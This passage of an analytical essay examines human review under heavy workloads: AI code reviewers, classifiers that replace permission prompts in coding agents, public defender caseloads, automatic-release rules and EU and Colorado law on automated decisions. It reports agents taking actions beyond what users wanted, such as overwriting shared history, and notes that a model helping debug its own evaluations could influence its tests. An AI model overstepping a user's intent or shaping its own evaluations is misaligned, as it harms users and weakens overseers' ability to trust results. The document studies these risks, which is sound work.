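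Meta's experience with loosening the rules is more persuasive. It raised the risk limit from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so that software handled harder changes, and safety did not get worse. But Meta would have to send a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers to learn whether they would have caught more.

OpenAI built its own AI code reviewer and deliberately let it stay quiet about some possible bugs. The company wanted each comment to be worth a programmer's attention, which it expressed as

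P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a missed bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another ten through lost trust. An AI reviewer should then report a bug only when the probability that it is real is at least 21%. If the people reading its comments become so busy that each check effectively counts as ten minutes, the threshold rises to 29%. An AI reviewer that follows this rule will therefore report fewer possible bugs when human attention is scarcer.

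ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* says that the AI reviewer handles more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and that OpenAI's programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. These figures are good evidence that people find the comments useful, but they don't measure the share of bugs the reviewer finds.

### Permission prompts

AI agents also run commands, and a bad command can delete a database or publish confidential files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before running many commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

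A low override rate like this could mean that nearly all the commands were fine. OpenAI's automated replacement for such prompts approves a larger share, 99.1%. A comparison within Claude Code is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for whole tasks. Part of the difference must be taste, since there are many ways to plan a task and few reasons to object to a command that lists a folder. But the difference also suggests that people will engage with a decision when it comes up rarely and clearly matters.

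Users also turn off approval prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let the agent run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, however, so many have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit practically anything.

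Here the reviewer herself removes the review step. Unlike the benefits agency, a programmer who loses her own files bears the harm herself, and she may still decide that avoiding the interruptions is worth the risk. At work, a leaked password or a deleted customer database does far more harm to her employer than to her.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's "auto mode" now sends each consequential action to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks it, instead of asking a person to approve it. To compare the classifier with human approval, the company hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run.

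The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands, and the classifier and testers together would have stopped 943. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, so having reviewers like these check what the software lets through would add very little.

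Testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it accounts for only a small share of the misses. If every tester had performed at the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Some of the decline may also reflect who was still being tested rather than how tired they were, because people who click quickly may get through more prompts.

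The result probably understates what a careful engineer can do. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and an odd-looking command might have seemed like part of the exercise. Someone running a production database would presumably notice an attempt to delete it more often than one time in seven. Anthropic also sells the product and says that customers using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. But the experiment is large and used planted errors, and the gap is far too wide for these weaknesses to explain easily.

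Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What the automated reviewers miss

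Error rates for automated reviewers depend heavily on the cases in the test.

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands planted among testers' prompts | Anthropic's classifier | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | Anthropic's classifier (earlier version) | 17% |
| Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | OpenAI's Auto-review | 9.7% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | Anthropic's auto mode | 81% |

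The last figure comes from an outside stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. A test of ambiguous requests will produce a much higher miss rate than ordinary use. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

The earlier version of Anthropic's classifier worked in two stages. A quick filter missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions it should have caught, but it would have blocked 850 of every 10,000 harmless ones. A second, slower stage rechecked whatever the filter had flagged, which cut the false alarms to 40 in 10,000 but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic, like OpenAI with its code reviewer, gave up some detection so that people would not be interrupted too often. Human attention therefore still limits how much the system catches, even though people no longer review most actions.

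In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the agent took this as permission to overwrite shared history. The user knows what she meant, but the classifier can't get that knowledge from more computing power. Anthropic still advises people to review changes to high-stakes systems carefully themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

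Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who built OpenAI's automated reviewer, also warn in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that nobody should treat the reviewer as a guarantee of security. In their illustrative count of its use inside the company, 9,280 of 10,000 actions take place within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. The reviewer examines the other 720 and refuses seven. In four of those cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, and in three it stops to ask the user.

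A person who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to read them. Much of the benefit comes from the sandbox, which makes review unnecessary for more than nine in ten actions before any AI has to judge them. However, nobody looks at the 713 approved actions, including the ones the automated reviewer approved by mistake.

Automated reviewers don't get bored, and there is no reason to think that they miss more errors when errors become rare, as people do. A company can measure their detection rate on thousands of cases overnight, while few companies have ever measured their staff's. However, automated reviewers may share blind spots with the AI they check, as Pistillo and colleagues warned, or with each other. Two reviewers that each miss 11% of dangerous commands will together miss only about 1.2% if their errors are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if they misunderstand the same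 commands.

In a study of peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so the overlap isn't simply shared error, but a second AI reviewer still adds less that is new than a person would. The papers were mainly about science, so the result may not carry over to reviewing commands. A different kind of reviewer is also useful only if she actually reads the material, as the testers' poor record on the classifier's 116 misses illustrates.

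### Who answers for an action nobody approved

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security division, told The Register in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, then do an okay job, and that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (reported in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

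His account of the decline matches what happened to Anthropic's testers over a session, although they didn't do well at the start either. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, make the same observation about users of the coding tool Cursor. All of these companies sell AI agents, which, as Hembree points out about Amazon, are worth less to customers if a person must approve every step. This incentive is a reason to want independent tests, which are still scarce.

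Brandwine instead proposes that a named person stay responsible for whatever her agent does, whether or not she saw it, with tight limits on the agent's permissions and a full record of its actions. If his agent writes a script that causes an outage, he says, he is still responsible. That gives people a reason to be careful about what they let agents do, but it is fair only if they can choose to run fewer agents. If a company tells staff to run dozens and then blames them for an action they had no time to examine, the arrangement could create the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

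### Time spent managing agents at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees instead built tools to summarise and monitor the work. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that the share of such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and that agents in the research teams worked 19 hours for every hour people did.

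Agents often sat idle until somebody replied. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in agents' sessions came from waiting for people. In the Korean summary, the claim is stronger: waiting took up about 80% of the session time. That fits better with Hochstein (2026), who notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spent more time waiting than working.

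Hochstein also points out that the research doesn't examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. When a benefits office falls behind, claimants go without money, but an idle agent suffers nothing and costs little. The pressure to answer an agent quickly comes from wanting its output, or from a dashboard that shows it waiting. A company could protect its reviewers' time by tolerating idle agents, but a court with a full docket doesn't have that option.

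Like the company that doubled its output, Anthropic saw no obvious fall in quality. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that engineers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than human-written code. The comparison is limited because staff had not adopted the agents at random, and counting reversions misses the same problems here as elsewhere.

The longer-term problem may be a shortage of people able to review code. Junior staff fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires to 9%. Programmers have usually learned to spot bad code by writing code themselves and having a senior colleague criticise it. If other companies hire similarly, the number of qualified reviewers could shrink while the amount of code keeps growing.

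### Testing models before release

AI companies also review the models themselves, checking before release whether a new model could help with an attack or behaves deceptively. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers found some of that model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

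Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and repeat them for each new version, which no team of people could do. But they cover only what somebody thought of beforehand. People made the late discoveries in GPT-4 by exploring the model, and exploratory testing is the part that a short deadline is most likely to cut.

Anthropic disclosed a related problem in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Under time pressure, staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that ran its own evaluations and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use such a role to influence its own tests. It considered the practice reasonable for this model because it had found no sign of such aims, but expected the practice to become riskier as models improved.

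An unintentional fault in evaluation software could also do harm. It can distort every score that managers rely on when deciding whether to release a model, whereas a classifier that wrongly allows a command usually harms only one project. The person reading the scores has no reason to suspect the fault. Rerunning some of the tests with software written by a person or another company's model should expose many such faults, but it would take more time from staff who already have too little.

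## Workload limits, automatic stops and legal tests of review

AI companies largely decide for themselves how many people test a model and for how long. Courts and legislatures sometimes take such decisions away from an institution by capping the number of cases one person handles, stopping a case that nobody has reviewed in time, or defining what counts as human review.

American courts have enforced time limits on detention for decades. European courts and regulators have applied the EU's rule on automated decisions in a few cases. Nobody has yet enforced the human oversight article of the EU's AI Act or Colorado's new rules on automated decisions.

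### Setting hours per case by expert consensus

Public defenders have the best-known workload limits. In 1973 a national commission recommended that a defender take no more than 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year. A defender working 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, or 2,080 hours, would have about 14 hours per felony. The commission was writing before body cameras and mobile phones, which can add many hours of material to an ordinary case.

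The National Public Defense Workload Study (2023), by the RAND Corporation, the American Bar Association and others, replaced those figures with hours for each type of case. The researchers reviewed 17 earlier state studies, then asked 33 experienced defence lawyers how long a lawyer needs to represent a client reasonably well, which may be much longer than lawyers currently spend. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see how the group answered, and revise their own figures until they converge.

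| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases a year at 2,080 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Felony with a possible sentence of life without parole | 286 | 7 |
| Murder | 248 | 8 |
| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
| Low-level misdemeanour | 13.8 | 150 |
| Probation or parole violation | 13.5 | 154 |

The new standard gives a minor misdemeanour about as much time as the old one gave the average felony.

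Everyone on the panel was a defence lawyer. Defence lawyers know the work best, but they also have an interest in smaller caseloads, and nobody on the panel had to pay for them. Their agreement doesn't show that the figure is right, since people with similar training may share the same mistaken view. The study did not test whether clients whose lawyers spend 35 hours on a low-level felony do better than clients whose lawyers spend 20. Mahler's work on randomly varying caseloads could eventually help answer that.

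The alternative, timing lawyers at work, has a worse flaw. If an overloaded lawyer has only three hours for a case, the study would record three hours, and a standard based on that figure would preserve the shortage it was meant to correct. An agency would make the same mistake if it used its own logs to set review times for AI decisions. It should instead test how many known errors its reviewers catch at different speeds.

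### Washington's limits and California's lack of them

Washington State has based a binding caseload limit on the new hours. Its old standard allowed a lawyer 150 felonies or up to 400 misdemeanours a year. In June 2025 the state's Supreme Court cut this to 47 felony credits or 120 misdemeanour credits. Serious cases use more credits, with a low-level felony counting as one and a murder as seven. Forty-seven felonies at 35 hours each come to 1,645 hours, which leaves a lawyer some time for training, holidays and administration.

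The state bar had proposed phasing in the limit over about three years. Counties, which pay for most public defence in Washington, warned that they could not afford or recruit enough lawyers. The court let them reduce caseloads in yearly steps from January 2026, with a deadline of 2036. Cost pressure therefore weakened the limit before it took effect, although the longer schedule may protect more clients if counties would have ignored the shorter one.

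Washington's lawyers must also certify every quarter that they comply with the standards. This helps enforce the limit, because a lawyer who certifies falsely risks her licence. But it also leaves it to lawyers to object, even though their income may depend on accepting the cases.

California has no binding limit on public defenders' workloads, and *California Public Defense Workloads and Staffing* (Brink, Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that their caseloads far exceeded the national standards. Public defender offices typically had 20% to 45% fewer lawyers than the prosecutors' offices they faced. None of the 33 offices that supplied verified staffing figures had the recommended number of investigators, social workers and other support staff, so lawyers were filing paperwork and requesting records themselves.

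Lawyers told the researchers that they often couldn't meet clients, finish reading the evidence, investigate the facts or prepare for trial. They skipped or delayed work for some clients to concentrate on others. The equivalent in an AI review office would be a reviewer who reads only the files that look alarming and approves the rest without reading them.

The report isn't independent support for the hours in the national study. Malia Brink, who led the report, also co-wrote the study, and the comparison assumes that the study's hours are right. The staffing gaps and the lawyers' descriptions of skipped work don't depend on that assumption.

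About half of California's chief defenders had compared their caseloads with the national standards and found that they needed far more lawyers. Most had still not slowed or refused new appointments. Brink and colleagues report that the defenders feared clients would go to less effective contract lawyers and that county officials would retaliate, perhaps by cutting their budgets. The report therefore recommends workload limits, state money and legal protection for offices that decline cases. Without similar protection, reviewers of AI decisions who are allowed to refuse files above their quota will probably keep accepting them.

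### What happens to the cases above the limit

Suppose a county has ten defenders and 1,000 low-level felonies a year. Each lawyer takes 100 cases and can give each one about 16 hours. If the county limits each lawyer to 47 cases without hiring anyone, the ten lawyers can properly defend 470 people, and the other 530 have no lawyer. The county would need 22 lawyers to represent everyone.

The limit protects quality for people who get a lawyer, but it may leave the others worse off than before, because even an overloaded lawyer can ask for bail or spot an obvious defect in the charges. The number of people waiting for a lawyer would also grow by 530 a year unless courts dismissed cases or prosecutors filed fewer.

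A January 2022 report for the American Bar Association estimated that Oregon had 592 full-time defence lawyers and needed 1,888. The state had begun to limit how many cases its contract lawyers took, and a growing number of people could not get a lawyer. By spring 2025, nearly 4,000 people facing charges had none.

Oregon's lawyers were short of time before the limits, so the limits didn't create the shortage. They made it more visible, because people without lawyers are easier to count than people with inadequate ones. They also shifted much of the harm from clients with hurried lawyers to people with no lawyer.

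### The 48-hour rule

An automatic stop is a rule that a case cannot proceed, or a person must be released, if the required review has not happened in time. It can make the institution bear the consequences of delay.

American law has had a partial version of this since *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). When police arrest someone without a warrant, no judge has yet checked whether they had probable cause. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court required a prompt check but didn't say how prompt. Riverside County in California allowed two days, excluding weekends and holidays, so a person arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving.

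The court held, by five votes to four, that a decision within 48 hours, including weekends, is generally soon enough. If the county meets the deadline, the arrested person must prove that the delay was still unreasonable, for example because police were using the time to look for evidence that would justify the arrest. After 48 hours, the government must show that an emergency or another extraordinary circumstance caused the delay. A busy court calendar or the wish to combine several hearings does not qualify. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that 24 hours was enough time.

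People have been able to enforce the rule through lawsuits for more than thirty years, but its effect is more limited than it appears. The Supreme Court did not say that a jail must release a person once the deadline passes, and unlawful detention does not cancel a later conviction. New York's highest court went further in the same year, holding that a person who waits more than 24 hours to see a judge is entitled to release unless the state can explain the delay.

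New York's rule was severely strained in June 2020, when police made mass arrests at protests during the pandemic. The Legal Aid Society sought the release of more than 100 people whom police had held for over 24 hours. A Manhattan judge refused, accepting the crisis as an explanation for the delay. An automatic stop with an emergency exception is therefore least reliable during a surge, when reviewers are most likely to fall behind.

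The 48-hour rule ensures that a judge sees the file, but neither deadline sets a standard for how carefully she must review it. Under *Gerstein*, a judge can decide probable cause from a written police statement, without hearing witnesses or having a defence lawyer present. A magistrate with forty statements to read before a deadline can comply by spending a minute on each. The Utah judges who approved warrants in a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds were also deciding probable cause, from much the same kind of document.

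### Releasing people who have no lawyer

Oregon's shortage of defense lawyers led to a stronger automatic stop. Walter Betschart and other people in jail without lawyers sued, and in November 2023 a federal judge, Michael McShane, ordered sheriffs to release anyone who still had no lawyer seven days after a first court appearance. State judges could attach conditions to the release. The order excluded people charged with murder and those who had dismissed their own lawyers.

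The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld the order by two votes to one in *Betschart v. Oregon* (2024). The majority said that Oregon could solve the problem overnight by paying appointed lawyers more.

Well over a year after McShane's order, nearly 4,000 people in Oregon still had no lawyer, and most of them were not in jail. The order gave the state a reason to find lawyers for jailed defendants first. Defendants waiting at home, some perhaps unable to get a job because of the charge, had no such protection.

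The Oregon Supreme Court closed much of that gap in February 2026. In *State v. Roberts*, it held that a court must dismiss the charges if a defendant has gone without a lawyer for 60 consecutive days in a misdemeanour case or 90 in a felony case. Prosecutors can file the charges again later.

Massachusetts offers some evidence that automatic stops can make a state spend money. Since 2004 its courts have had a protocol for shortages of defense lawyers, under which they release a jailed defendant after seven days without a lawyer and dismiss the case after 45. In 2025 many of the private lawyers who handle most of the state's appointed cases stopped accepting new ones in a dispute over pay. A judge activated the protocol in early July, and by late that month courts were dismissing cases in batches. In August the legislature raised the lawyers' pay by $20 an hour in two steps and funded more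 staff defenders.

The protocol probably sped this up, because released defendants and dismissed charges embarrass officials more than a queue does. But the lawyers' refusal to work also created pressure, so nobody can say how much the protocol contributed.

Stops also harm other people. A victim may see a strong case dismissed because the state didn't hire enough lawyers, and some released defendants will commit new crimes. These harms are easier to justify when the defendant faces a short jail stay on a minor charge than when the defendant is accused of a violent felony, which may be why McShane left out murder cases.

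### Why a stop can reward a hurried review

The benefits agency with 400 claims a day shows how an automatic stop affects an institution's incentives. If a quick look costs $1, a careful review costs $6 and each wrong refusal costs only $200, the agency would rather not review claims at all.

Suppose that, by law, a refusal lapses and the claimant gets her money unless a person reviews it within ten days. If each lapse costs the agency $500, a quick look that costs $1 is worth paying for. Careful review costs $5 more and is no better at preventing lapses, but it catches errors in another 1.2% of files, which saves the agency $2.40 per file. The agency will therefore introduce quick looks but not careful review.

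An automatic stop penalizes the institution for missing reviews but doesn't change the consequences of missing an error. To encourage careful checking, the law would also have to increase the consequences of errors or require a minimum depth of review.

A workload limit could ensure that each case gets a minimum level of attention. But a limit alone leaves people waiting for a lawyer, as in Oregon. If the only rule is an automatic stop, which ends a case when no lawyer is appointed in time, the state has an incentive to appoint lawyers who already have too many clients, because any appointment meets the deadline. If both rules apply, the state must hire more lawyers, bring fewer cases or accept dismissals. For AI decisions, the equivalent would be a maximum number of files per reviewer and a rule that refusals lapse if no one reviews them.

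An automatic stop also has to default to the safer outcome. If an approval can harm people, as with a licence for an unsafe clinic, letting unreviewed applications succeed would be dangerous. It is safer in such cases to let nothing take effect without review, but the applicant then bears the delay and the agency is under less pressure to hire reviewers.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

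Legal rules for AI cover whether a person took part in the decision and, in the stricter versions, what kind of role that person had. They mostly leave out caseloads and deadlines.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that are "solely" automated. Others emphasised that a person must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and the most demanding required "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition for some important decisions only if they receive meaningful human review.

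Green finds two flaws in these policies. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies provide "a false sense of security" and legitimise systems that governments should not be using. An official worried about an error-prone algorithm can add a human reviewer and use it without fixing it. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer.

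The argument depends partly on whether a government would drop the algorithm if it could not point to a reviewer. If it would, a nominal review step does serious harm. But Australia launched Robodebt and Michigan launched MiDAS without a person checking each decision, so governments do not always need a reviewer to point to. Green's claim about reviewers' ability is also too strong for some settings, such as call screening in Allegheny County.

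He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. He does not want governments to ban algorithms altogether, or to drop human reviewers and trust the software.

This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which knows most about its own system and can run the tests. The approach has two weaknesses under volume pressure. First, a pilot in which reviewers had ten minutes per file is weak evidence of how well they will review when they later have one. Second, whoever approves the justifications could also face more documents than they can read. An agency could address the first weakness by stating a maximum caseload in its justification and seeking fresh approval before exceeding it.

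### When a decision is "solely" automated in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the most influential of the 20 "solely" rules. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene.

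A literal reading of "solely" would encourage nominal review, because a company could have an employee click "approve" and then say that the decision was no longer solely automated. Under that reading, even the 1.2-second signatures of Cigna's doctors would count as human involvement.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

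The court based its judgment on what changes the outcome rather than on the formal division of work, and the same test would identify nominal review. It did not specify how much attention a loan officer must give a case before she no longer "draws strongly" on the score.

The best example of a court examining the reviewers is a Dutch case involving Uber. The company had deactivated several drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud, and it said its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained their qualifications and knowledge. Italy's data protection authority also fined the food delivery company Foodinho in 2021 and 2024, in cases that included unlawful automated decisions about its riders.

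Article 22 has a short enforcement record for a law that has applied since 2018, and part of that record concerns the quality of review. People who are refused rarely know how long anyone looked at their file, and the Uber drivers brought their case with help from a union and a campaign group.

### Article 14 and the people who must oversee AI

Article 14 of the AI Act is more detailed than the GDPR. Companies that build a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

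One provision is more like a rule for courts than a design standard. When police use a system to identify someone at a distance by their face or another physical characteristic, they generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. That could have helped Robert Williams in Detroit, but only if the second person had looked for other evidence.

Article 14 does not set a maximum caseload or a minimum time per decision. A bank could buy well-designed software, train its staff, give them authority to reject the software's recommendations, and then assign each person 400 cases a day. A regulator could argue that this caseload breaches the duty to support staff, but the article has no figure to measure it against.

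The article was due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There will be no enforcement record for at least another year.

### Colorado asks for evidence about the reviewer

Colorado comes closest to writing workload into a legal test. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the legislature replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, and told the attorney general to write rules before the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, healthcare, insurance and public benefits.

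The Act applies only if the technology "materially influences" such a decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. An employer could easily say that its recruiters glance at the AI score but make up their own minds, and an applicant could hardly prove otherwise.

The attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, reverse the burden. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the text. Rule 6.2 presumes that an output influenced the decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person and the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

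- She independently reviewed or analysed substantial information apart from the AI's output.
- She "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review, and knew the subject well enough.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In Rule 6.3's example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she just hires the top name on a ranked list.

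The time requirement is unusual and could make caseload a legal issue. An earlier draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of an employer that uses AI to choose ten of 87 applicants to interview. If a recruiter had one hour to review all 87, each would get about 41 seconds. The employer would struggle to argue that this was enough time to analyse substantial information independently, whatever its policy.

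Evidence of disagreement is easier to manufacture. An employer could tell recruiters to reject a few highly ranked candidates at random each month and keep the records. The evidence would deserve much more weight if it showed that a recruiter had a good reason to disagree and wrote it down at the time.

### What an employer gains by proving real review

The Colorado General Assembly defined covered technology as technology used to materially influence an important decision. If an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the score did not materially influence its decision, it not only answers the complaint but also takes the tool outside the Act, and it owes rejected applicants none of the Act's duties.

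Staney reports that under those duties, an employer must explain within 30 days of a rejection what role the tool played. If the applicant asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within ten days and finish the review within 45, without using AI. The burden of these duties gives employers a financial reason to fund independent review at the start, which may be the rules' best feature.

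It also has a weakness, because an employer at first decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough. An employer that wrongly concludes its recruiters were independent sends no explanation, so the applicant has little reason to suspect that the Act applied to her. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, noted that the August draft offered two possible standards and that current workflows would meet the second more easily, which would put more tools outside the Act.

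Even an applicant who gets an explanation may learn little about the review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft includes a sample notice to a student stating that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". This would be true whether the reviewer spent a careful hour on the case or glanced at it for five seconds. The draft was stricter about the tool, since an organisation that could not explain how it influenced a decision would not comply.

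Under the Act, the right to human review after a rejection also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This again makes review depend on cost, but from the organisation's point of view. A landlord may argue that review isn't commercially reasonable if reviewing a rejected rental application costs more than the landlord stands to lose from a mistake, even if the applicant has lost a home.

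California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and require less. Zweifel-Keegan describes a three-part test of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. As in Colorado, a business that meets the test falls outside the rules, but California's test does not mention time and has no equivalent of Colorado's presumption. A reviewer with 41 seconds per applicant might meet two of these requirements but fail the one on analysis, which is the hardest for an outsider to check.

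### Why Colorado has not enforced its rules

It is not yet known whether Colorado's employers will comply with the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, organisations have 60 days to correct a violation, and rejected applicants gain no new right to sue. In the Riverside, Betschart and Uber cases, by contrast, the people harmed by missing or inadequate review brought the cases themselves and did not have to wait for an official to act.

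The attorney general's office has also said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw (2026) quotes this statement in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. He objects that the statement isn't binding and doesn't define those words. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for an estimate of what compliance will cost.

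The request for an estimate is reasonable. If the rules work, employers will need more hours of human attention, and Colorado should know roughly how many. A delay is harder to justify for large employers, which could start keeping records of their recruiters' work now.

The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier version of Colorado's law (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Staney reports that a court order in that case bars Colorado from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge rules. The Act will presumably start on 1 January as planned, but until the order ends, an employer whose recruiters spend 41 seconds on each applicant faces no penalty under the Act.

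## Hidden test cases, random audits and staged reductions in review

Colorado's rules cover whether a recruiter had enough time to judge an applicant for herself, but not whether she notices when the AI is wrong. An employer can test this by planting cases with known answers or by auditing finished decisions at random. It can also withdraw human review in stages and check for errors at each stage.

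### Fake cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center analyses drugs, blood, guns, fingerprints and DNA, mainly for the city's police. Since September 2015 it has mixed fake cases in with the real ones its analysts receive. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory makes them.

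A quality division that is separate from the analysts' sections and reports directly to senior management does this work. For a drink-driving case, its staff buy blood with a known alcohol level, remove the supplier's label and put the tubes in an ordinary police kit. They take the driver's name from a fake-name website and make up a licence number, but the case number comes from the police department's records system. For drug cases, they mostly use drugs the police were about to destroy. For fingerprint cases, staff volunteers leave their own prints, which the local database holds under false names.

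Several police officers let the quality division request tests in their names. The division tells the officer about each fake case so that he doesn't give it away if an analyst calls with a question.

The laboratory aims for fake cases equal to 5% of each section's output. Its monthly targets in 2018 included 30 drug cases, 14 blood samples, ten fingerprint comparisons and one firearms case. Forensic Resources' *Houston in the Blind* reports a plan for 800 tests that year. Some sections seem to have fallen short. At 30 a month, the drugs section would have received 360 fake cases in a year, but it had received only 291 in the three years since its tests began.

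By the end of 2018 analysts had completed 901 fake cases and spotted 51 of them, or about 6%. In the drugs section they spotted 11%. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand. One examiner correctly identified a test, saying that the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun before. The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for each test they identify and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. This scheme makes analysts more suspicious, but the quality division learns from their guesses which results to discount and how to improve the next batch.

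### What counted as an error

The laboratory classed all 901 results as satisfactory. When a result surprised the quality division, the division itself had made the mistake. In one case, the division had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs.

The tests did expose two weaknesses in procedure. An analyst copying text messages from a phone captured only parts of them. In a drugs case, a supervisor and then an analyst overlooked a ticked box for a fingerprint examination, and testing the drugs first made that examination impossible. The laboratory rewrote its phone instructions and added a third person to check whether the box was ticked. Nobody had designed the drugs case to test for this oversight, so a realistic fake case can reveal errors its makers weren't looking for.

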